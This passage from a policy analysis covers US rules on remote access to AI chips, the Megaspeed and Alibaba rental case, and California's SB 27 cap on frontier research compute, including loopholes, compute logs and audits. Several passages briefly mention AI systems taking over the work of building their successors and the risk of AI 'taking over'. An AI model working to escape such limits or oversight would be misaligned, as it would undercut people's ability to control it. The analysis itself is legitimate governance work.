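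Heim and Egan argued that rentals are easier to control than sales. An exporter can't monitor a chip's use or take it back after shipping it, but a compute provider can measure how much computing each customer uses and cut the customer off at any time. They therefore opposed a general ban on renting to Chinese companies and wanted providers to identify their largest customers and refuse those on the Entity List. They warned that a wider ban would send customers to less regulated countries and encourage China to build its own capacity.

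The evidence that Chinese developers rent chips in third countries varies in quality. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of training its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia servers that it accessed through Thailand. Gear Live notes that no court or agency has ruled on this allegation. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, has referred to reports of similar access in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The most detailed evidence comes from the records of the Singapore company Megaspeed, which include a customer's name, quantities and prices.

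### The remote-access rule of November 2026

At the end of August, the Commerce Department was reportedly still drafting a rule on remote access. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, so it already applies while the department collects comments until 19 January 2027. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to the scandal over Nvidia and Megaspeed. According to a Bureau of Industry and Security press release, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

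The rule addresses remote logins by regulating the chips. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre will provide "significant" computing power, directly or indirectly, to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, another embargoed country or Macau. If the data centre starts serving such companies later, its owner or operator must get a licence. Data centres that served them before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027.

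BIS had already used a similar test in January, in a licensing policy (Federal Register, 2026) that requires applicants for certain chip exports to list remote users who are in China or have a Chinese ultimate parent. The November rule makes the user's parent decisive for data centres in general.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients. This unit multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. For a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16 bits:

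1,000 × 16 = 16,000 units per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips

It took 100,000 such chips to reach the cluster threshold in the revoked executive order. At 40% of their rated speed, 750 chips would need more than a year to perform the 10²⁵ operations of the EU threshold and over ten years to reach California's 10²⁶. BIS has set the limit far below what a developer needs for a frontier model, which makes sense if BIS wants to deny computing power and not just learn who is training the largest models.

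The rule adds together data centres that are linked to share work, unlike the 2023 order, which counted only machines at a single site. Take two data centres that each rent 500 chips to Chinese companies. Each provides 8,000,000 units, which does not exceed the threshold. If they are linked, their combined 16,000,000 units do exceed it and they need a licence. Otherwise, they probably don't need one. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the chips that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

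The limit seems to apply to each data centre or linked group, not to each customer. If so, a Chinese developer could rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected data centres, for a total of 7,000, provided the data centres had no other large Chinese customers. The developer would struggle to train one big model across ten separate sites, but it could run experiments or serve finished models. To close this gap, BIS would have to use providers' records to add up each customer's chips across all providers.

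There is also an exemption for "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that picks videos for users of a social media app. A large Chinese internet company could need thousands of chips for this purpose and then use some of them to train a language model. The provider would have to find out how the company was using the chips.

Another part of the rule requires a licence for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. The parent test that restricts Chinese groups also exempts companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent from this requirement, if the exporter reports the transaction.

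Morrison Foerster calls some of the department's claims about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable". The department may also have a weaker legal basis for regulating new rentals until Congress passes the Remote Access Security Act, because the bill is meant to give it that authority.

Gear Live reports several objections to controls on remote access. Charles Mok argued in The Diplomat that broad restrictions could drive legitimate customers in third countries to Chinese cloud companies. The November rule is narrower, because a Thai company with no Chinese parent may still rent as many chips as it likes. But cautious providers may turn away customers whose ownership is unclear, giving them reason to go elsewhere. Another objection, from a Carnegie Endowment survey of the debate, is that American agencies can learn what Chinese developers are building when those developers rent American-linked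 computers, though only if somebody collects the information. Enforcement is perhaps the biggest worry, since the Government Accountability Office has found that policing physical exports already stretches BIS.

### Who used Megaspeed's chips?

Megaspeed is a compute provider based in Singapore, with seven subsidiaries in five other markets, according to Cheong and Liang (2026) in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*. Its corporate shell dates from 2015, when it was called 7Road International, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a Bloomberg story published by Free Malaysia Today, says Alice Huang founded the cloud business in 2023. Nvidia approved Megaspeed as a partner within four days, and it became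 Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia.

Two allegations are easy to confuse. One is that somebody smuggled chips into China without the required licence. The other is that the chips stayed in Southeast Asia while Chinese companies used them remotely, which was much less clearly illegal before November 2026.

Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing since December 2025. It said that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had inspected its sites over six months and found no evidence of illicit transfers. Nvidia said that claims of diversion to China had been "thoroughly investigated and debunked last year", according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). The same report says that the Commerce Department passed its investigation to the Justice Department and that Singapore is investigating Megaspeed over suspected fraud. An inspection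 can answer the allegation that chips were diverted if the inspectors find all the machines where they should be, but it can't answer the allegation about remote use, because nobody can tell who is logged in to a server by looking at it.

Internal records that Reuters reviewed are more directly relevant to the second allegation. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) reports that the records contain 110 entries from 2024 and 2025 worth about $13.3 billion, although this total includes deposits, loans and overlapping transactions. One customer that appears repeatedly, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singapore company that belongs to Alibaba, the Chinese technology group.

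In March 2025, the records list refundable deposits from Apex of $2.12 billion for 615 computing modules and $1.52 billion for 440 systems, all with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Four months later, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ordered 249 Blackwell modules for $804 million and extra components for $136 million. Per system, this comes to:

Deposit: ($2.12 billion + $1.52 billion) ÷ 1,055 ≈ $3.45 million

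Purchase: ($804 million + $136 million) ÷ 249 ≈ $3.78 million

The comparison is rough because the machines may not be identical, but if Apex paid these deposits, it covered roughly 90% of the cost of such a system. Two other entries also suggest that Megaspeed bought hardware for a particular customer. Speedmatrix ordered 2,248 servers with Nvidia's H200 chips, and Apex had an agreement for the same number of computing modules.

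One supplementary agreement adds 44,820 petaflops, or about 4.5 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. That is about 15 times the new threshold if the figure refers to 4-bit operations and 60 times if it refers to 16-bit operations. It is less than half the 10²⁰ threshold in the revoked executive order, so this supplement alone would not have formed a reportable cluster under that order.

Speedmatrix's largest orders come to about 70,000 chips, assuming eight per server and 72 per Blackwell module. Even if each chip were only as fast as the older H100, together they could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about six weeks.

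Reuters could not establish which orders Megaspeed's suppliers fulfilled, who used all the equipment, or whether the parties obtained any licences they needed. The corporate structure makes these questions harder to answer. The records include about $300 million of cloud contracts between Megaspeed's Singapore and Malaysian subsidiaries. If Apex buys capacity that the Singapore company gets from Speedmatrix, the customer in Speedmatrix's books is another Megaspeed company. Speedmatrix rents space from data centre owners, who may know only their immediate tenant.

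The table applies four possible tests to chips that Apex rents from Megaspeed, assuming the chips are outside China and the records are accurate.

| What the regulator checks | Result |
|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Southeast Asia |
| Who owns them, and that owner's headquarters | Megaspeed, Singapore |
| Who paid for them | Largely Apex, through its deposits |
| Whose work runs on them, and that user's ultimate parent | Apex, or other Alibaba companies; Alibaba, China |

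A check of location or ownership misses Alibaba. Financing is a strong hint, much as statisticians treat near-total government funding as a sign that a body belongs to government. But a refundable deposit does not make the customer an owner. Only the test of use, which BIS adopted in November, directly identifies the group that benefits from the chips. It works even if Megaspeed is independent, so a regulator doesn't have to prove that Megaspeed is a front.

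The United States has since put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist, citing the risk that chips could be diverted to China. It also listed Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, and the data centre company DayOne then cut ties with Speedmatrix, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026). While the rule on affiliates is suspended, listing Megaspeed alone could have left Speedmatrix outside the restrictions.

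Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, answered questions from House lawmakers for more than 11 hours behind closed doors on 1 December 2026 and testified to the Senate Banking Committee two days later. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he told the committee. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards. Senators also questioned him about his undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that senators raised the possibility of subpoenaing Nvidia board members. The committee authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

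Huang's admission about smuggling is a change of emphasis for his company, which had called the claims about Megaspeed debunked. Both statements can be true if other companies did the smuggling. Regulators cannot tell from either statement who was using the chips that stayed in Southeast Asia.

### Evidence of developers avoiding reporting thresholds

None of these cases documents a developer using leases or affiliates to stay below a reporting threshold. The subsidiaries in Malaysia and Megaspeed's customers wanted chips they could not freely import into China. Even the accusation against Moonshot AI is about access to restricted hardware, not keeping a training run under 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations.

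In 2023, Heim and Egan called the tactic of splitting rentals to stay below the threshold "structuring", after the bank customers who split up their transactions, and said the government should watch for it. They suggested that cloud companies report every six months how much computing power they rent to each region, including amounts below the threshold, because a sudden rise in medium-sized contracts could be an early sign of splitting. Providers could also use *private set intersection*, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists.

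Such a case has had little chance to come to light, because American quarterly reporting never began and the European Commission has been able to enforce its rules only since August 2026. A developer that stayed below a threshold would also leave no report to examine. The lack of a case among these examples is therefore weak evidence that developers comply.

The export cases show that companies will make elaborate and expensive arrangements to get chips. Few would probably do the same to avoid a reporting duty, because testing and paperwork cost little compared with the chips.

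## California's proposed cap on research computing

SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would limit research itself, which would give developers much more reason to look for a way round the law. State senator Josh Becker, a Democrat, introduced it on 7 December 2026, the first day of California's new legislative session. Its sponsors are Attorney General Rob Bonta and two advocacy groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project. The legislature has not yet considered the bill, and several of its most important numbers are still blank.

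### What the bill would require

SB 27 would apply to "very large frontier developers", those that have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier research, including staff pay. Becker said it would apply to the five labs moving fastest but didn't name them, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

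Two limits would take effect on 1 April 2027. The first would cap the share of computing used for frontier research, which covers training, experiments and running AI agents that do research. Under the second, the *deployment lag*, a covered developer would have to wait a set time after last changing a model before using it to automate its own research. During the wait, it could still train and test the model, serve it to customers and use it for safety and security. The bill leaves both the cap's percentage and the length of the wait blank.

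The state's Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter. It could also require developers to spend a minimum share of their computing on reducing risk. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, the office would have to make findings and consider less burdensome options before taking such steps.

Covered developers would also publish monthly reports on what their models can do and how they divide their computing between research, safety and customers. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) says these reports would be independently verified. But Lifland and colleagues point out that verification is not required until 1 October 2028, 18 months after the cap starts, and that the regulator has no power to audit before then. They work at the AI Futures Project, which advised the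 Secure AI Project on the bill, and they expect AI to reach the level of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If they are right, the cap would depend on the developers' own figures during the most important months.

### What a developer gains by avoiding the cap

The US Commerce Department estimated that its proposed quarterly reports would have taken each company about 333 hours of staff time a year. A cap on research computing could be a much greater burden, because it could force a developer to give up most of its research. Suppose a developer has 100 units of computing power and uses 66 of them for research. Under a 20% cap, it would have to shift 46 units, or about 70% of its research computing, to other work, while any rival outside the law could carry on as before.

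Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, spoke in favour of the bill at its launch. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that he said "companies are not willing to risk falling behind". He meant this as a reason to pass the law, but it is also a reason to expect developers to test the limits of what it covers.

The fines may not be large enough to deter violations. SB 27 would allow up to $1 million per violation per day, or a percentage of worldwide annual revenue if that is higher. The bill leaves this percentage blank too. If the developer's computing costs $10 billion a year, the 46 units are worth $4.6 billion. One violation at $1 million a day would cost $365 million a year, about 8% of that. But if the percentage were 0.1% and the developer had annual revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $50 million a day, or about $18 billion a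 year.

The table shows five things the developer could do under a 20% cap. Only one of them reduces its research.

| What the developer does | Reported research | Reported total | Reported share | Research actually done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66 | 100 | 66% | 66 |
| Gives 46 research units to customers | 20 | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Moves 57.5 research units to a company that does not count | 8.5 | 42.5 | 20% | 66 |
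| Relabels 46 research units as safety work | 20 | 100 | 20% | 66 |
| Counts an affiliate that uses 230 units to serve customers | 66 | 330 | 20% | 66 |

The developer has to move 57.5 units out, and not just 46, because each unit it moves also shrinks the total:

(66 − 57.5) ÷ (100 − 57.5) = 8.5 ÷ 42.5 = 20%

If the law counts both companies, the share goes back to 66%:

(8.5 + 57.5) ÷ (42.5 + 57.5) = 66 ÷ 100 = 66%

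Counting affiliates has the opposite effect in the last row, where a developer that belongs to a large cloud computing group would want the whole group counted. The law therefore has to specify in advance which affiliates count, and use the same set for both research and the total, so that developers can't choose. Even then, a group with a big cloud business could do more research than a stand-alone laboratory under the same percentage. An absolute limit on research operations would treat the two alike, but lawmakers would have to keep adjusting it as chips improve.

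Requiring a minimum share of computing for customers has the same weakness as capping the share for research. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026) suggested requiring developers to spend, for example, at least 70% of their computing on serving customers. If the other 34 units in the example all serve customers, their share starts at 34% and rises to 80% once the developer has moved 57.5 research units out, enough to meet the 70% minimum.

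### Affiliates, rented chips and contractors

A developer could most easily put the 57.5 units in a subsidiary or sister company, because the developer would keep control of the staff, the code and the results. Lifland and colleagues list two main and six secondary concerns about SB 27, none about affiliates or leases. The drafters may have dealt with both, or the bill's first readers may have worried more about other gaps.

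California's existing AI law, SB 53, counts affiliates when measuring a developer's revenue but not its computing. If the new cap followed that pattern, the law would cover the developer in the example, but the developer could still report 20%. To prevent this, the law would have to count affiliates in the cap as well as in the test of which developers are large enough to be covered.

Rented chips should be less of a problem. Lifland and colleagues describe the cap as a limit on what a developer uses its computing for, and a developer uses the chips it rents. On this reading, a developer would gain nothing by selling its data centre to an investor and renting it back. The harder case is a cloud company that offers the developer's model to its own customers. If the chips it uses for this count towards the developer's total, the developer's research share falls, even though the developer does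 not control those chips.

Lifland and colleagues worry about contractors. A startup too small for the law to cover could do AI research with a covered developer's newest model. The startup would not have to wait for the deployment lag to end, and its computing would not count towards the developer's cap. The results could then get back to the developer.

A clause on affiliates would not cover the startup, because it is independent. The law could count research that a developer pays for or has a right to use, which would cover an ordinary contract. It would not cover a developer that buys the startup a year later or hires its researchers. But a law that counted every customer's research would make developers responsible for work they know nothing about, so payment and rights to the results are probably reasonable criteria.

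### Research on smaller models

A developer might be able to avoid the cap without using another company. According to Lifland and colleagues, the cap and the lag cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, so a developer could do its research with smaller ones. They consider this one of the bill's two main weaknesses.

A cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second and working at 40% of that speed, reaches 10²⁵ operations in less than three days:

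10²⁵ ÷ (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 250,000 seconds ≈ 2.9 days

It could train more than 120 models a year that each stay just under the threshold, and these models may be quite capable. Lifland and colleagues think algorithms already improve fast enough for a new model below 10²⁵ to beat the older, larger models that a lag of several months would allow.

The $1 billion test has a similar gap because it counts only research on models above the threshold. A developer that spent $1.5 billion on research, with $900 million going to large models and $600 million to small ones, would escape the law. Germany's parliament set a minimum for core-budget investment but left the government a similar choice in how to label spending, and the government used it. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption for small models. Removing the exemption from the cap would do little harm to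 small companies, which would still fall short of $1 billion.

### How to measure a research share

SB 27 counts operations but lets each developer choose how to measure them. This can change the result a great deal if a developer has several kinds of chip. Suppose it uses 60 old chips for research and 40 new ones to serve customers. The research share is:

- 60 ÷ (60 + 40) = 60% if every chip counts the same
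- 60 ÷ (60 + 80) = 43% if a new chip counts as two old ones
- 60 ÷ (60 + 160) = 27% if a new chip counts as four old ones

Each ratio could be defensible, since a new chip may be twice as fast as an older one at one kind of calculation and four times as fast at another. A developer could also consider the ratio when choosing which chips to use for research.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), published three weeks before the bill appeared, proposes a more detailed method. Each company would log all the computing it uses, measured in GPU-hours. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the most common kind of AI chip.) Because the log covers what a company uses, it should include the chips it rents as well as those it owns.

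For every job, the log records the type of chip, the time and the number of hours. For a research job, it must also list the owner, the code and the data. If an AI agent started the job, or the job started other jobs or agents, the log links them. Developers increasingly let AI agents run experiments, and without these links a company could record an agent's own computing as ordinary office use even when the agent is used mainly to launch research jobs.

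When the company answers a customer's question, the log records the customer's account, the model, the amount of text and whether the answer is later used for training. The company keeps a transcript unless its contract with the customer forbids it.

The company then converts the hours into one unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, and publishes the conversion ratios. This would at least let outsiders see whether a ratio favors the company. Lawmakers could go further and set the ratios themselves, so that two developers with the same chips and the same work would report the same share.

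Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with two sample disclosures, in percent of all computing:

| Use | Without a cap | With research limited to 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Research that improves capabilities | 64 | 19 |
| Customer answers later used for training | 2 | 1 |
| Serving customers, other | 19 | 51 |
| Checking for misuse | 4 | 11 |
| Other research, such as safety | 4 | 11 |
| Idle | 7 | 7 |

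The first two rows add up to the 66% and 20% in the earlier example. Idle chips, in the last row, lower the research share because they count toward the total. A developer could therefore do more research under the same cap by switching on new racks early and leaving them unused. Excluding idle chips from the total would remove this incentive. In the second disclosure, it would raise the research share from 20% to 20 ÷ 93 = 21.5%.

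### What counts as research

Dean and Larsen count computing as capabilities research if it improves what AI can do at all, even if it also makes AI safer. This includes experiments with algorithms and data, generating training data, training better models, and any use of AI inside the company that supports such work. AI systems and human reviewers would classify the computing jobs. Dean and Larsen admit that a crisp definition is hard to give and that there are many edge cases, but they think the exact line matters little as long as nobody can improve capabilities much with the computing that falls outside the definition.

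The strict rule makes relabelling harder, since a developer can't exempt a project from the cap by pointing to its safety benefits. But some useful safety research would compete with ordinary research for the same 20%. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful. A developer short of research computing might drop such a project, or describe it as having no effect on capabilities.

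In August, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues had suggested a way to avoid this problem. The developer would have to publish all the code and results from its safety computing, with limited exceptions, and auditors would not judge whether a project was really about safety. The developer would then have little reason to pass off valuable capabilities research as safety work, because competitors could read it. This rule is easier to enforce than a definition of safety research, although some safety research, such as work on biological weapons, might be too dangerous to publish.

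Dean and Larsen suggest a weaker form of publicity, in which the company would publish its overall figures every two weeks or so, along with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from the research it does not count as capabilities work. Projects that use more computing would be more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of this computing were mislabelled, the chance of all 30 picks missing it would be about 4% (0.9³⁰). If a hundredth were mislabelled, the chance would be about 74% (0.99³⁰). The sample would therefore probably reveal large-scale relabelling but miss small amounts, and it only works if readers can recognise capabilities research from the company's own descriptions.

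### What an auditor has to check

An outside auditor would verify each disclosure. Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method would work against a company determined to cheat. They argue that, with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even then.

If this means 6% of all computing, a developer that reports 20% might be using 26% for research, or 30% more than the cap allows. That would still be far below the 66% in the example, so a cap could have a large effect even with imperfect audits. But the 6% is an estimate for a system that nobody has built, and Larsen and Dean (2026) write in the blog version of the proposal that they are "not very confident in any given detail".

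A perfect audit of the log could also confirm a meaningless figure. If the developer has moved 57.5 units to another company, the log contains only 42.5 units, of which 8.5 really are for research. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, therefore has the auditor check both whether the computing it can see matches the company's description and whether the company has any computing it can't see.

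For the second check, the auditor needs an inventory from outside the log. Invoices from compute providers, records of chip purchases, and the leases and cloud commitments in the notes to company accounts would help. If a developer pays for 100 units and logs 42.5, the auditor can ask about the other 57.5. The developer's invoices would not cover computing that an affiliate pays for itself, so the auditor needs access to the whole group's records.

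Dean and Larsen would also have each company state explicitly that it does no capabilities research on outside computing and has not mislabelled any. A company that did such research through a contractor could then no longer claim that it had merely left something out. Dean and Larsen would put the disclosures in the safety framework that SB 53 already requires, then move them as soon as possible to documents that carry real legal liability, such as the company's financial reports. They expect that chief executives and boards would then check the figures more carefully to avoid signing a false statement.

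### The case for and against the cap

Becker argues that the race between developers is "eclipsing safety checks". His supporters want to slow that race before AI systems take over most of the work of building their successors. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay this "intelligence explosion" by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent AI from taking over, and would use it to adopt a more lasting policy. Lifland and colleagues also say SB 27 could "quite optimistically" achieve a one-year delay, and fear that even a cap without loopholes may come too late.

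Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, endorses the bill for similar reasons. He writes that a year earlier he would have been too worried about poor or overly aggressive implementation to endorse a bill like this one, but he now thinks the risk is worth taking. He also reports support from some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two companies whose research the cap would probably restrict. The pseudonymous commentator Roon was less sure and worried about fractional limits on computing. A limitation of fractional caps is that research can still grow as total computing grows. If a developer under a 20% cap doubles its computing from 100 to 200 units, its permitted research computing rises from 20 to 40.

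Some people who want to slow AI development, including Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, would rather rely on the deployment lag, which restricts the models a company may use internally. Replying to him in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge the cap to be about as good or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, since a cap works at once and a lag has more effect later. The lag does not depend on a percentage, so a developer can't satisfy it by enlarging its total computing power. But an affiliate outside the perimeter could still run the newest model for research, so the lag needs the same rule on affiliates.

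In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) raises a different doubt, about where the computing for safety should come from. In Gan's economic model, a laboratory divides its computing among capabilities research, safety research and customers. A regulator tries to lower the risk of catastrophe while limiting how much service customers lose and how long new capabilities are delayed. If the risk is 75% at full speed, taking computing from customers for early safety research reduces it to 51%. Also cutting capabilities research lowers it by at most one more percentage point under the best such rule Gan tested.

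This favours the bill's power to set a minimum for safety over its cap on research. But the 75% and the rate at which safety research reduces risk are both assumptions. The regulator in the model accepts only a limited delay, whereas many of SB 27's supporters see delay as the main benefit. A minimum for safety would need much the same accounting as a cap, since a developer could meet it by relabelling other research as safety work.

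In October 2026 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, complained that a federal draft with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). That complaint applies less to SB 27, which would cover a startup only if it also spent $1 billion a year on frontier research. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, written before the bill appeared, Leicht (2026) expects governments to try to slow AI development at some point but warns that many of the available mechanisms are flawed. It is hard to judge whether SB 27's mechanism is one of them, because the bill leaves the percentage, the wait and the maximum fine blank.

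Congress could also override the bill. A bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Newsweek, but nobody has formally introduced it. The updated FRONTIER Act would reportedly leave stronger state laws in place. If Congress passed the three-year block in 2027, California could lose the power to enforce its cap before independent verification of the developers' figures began.
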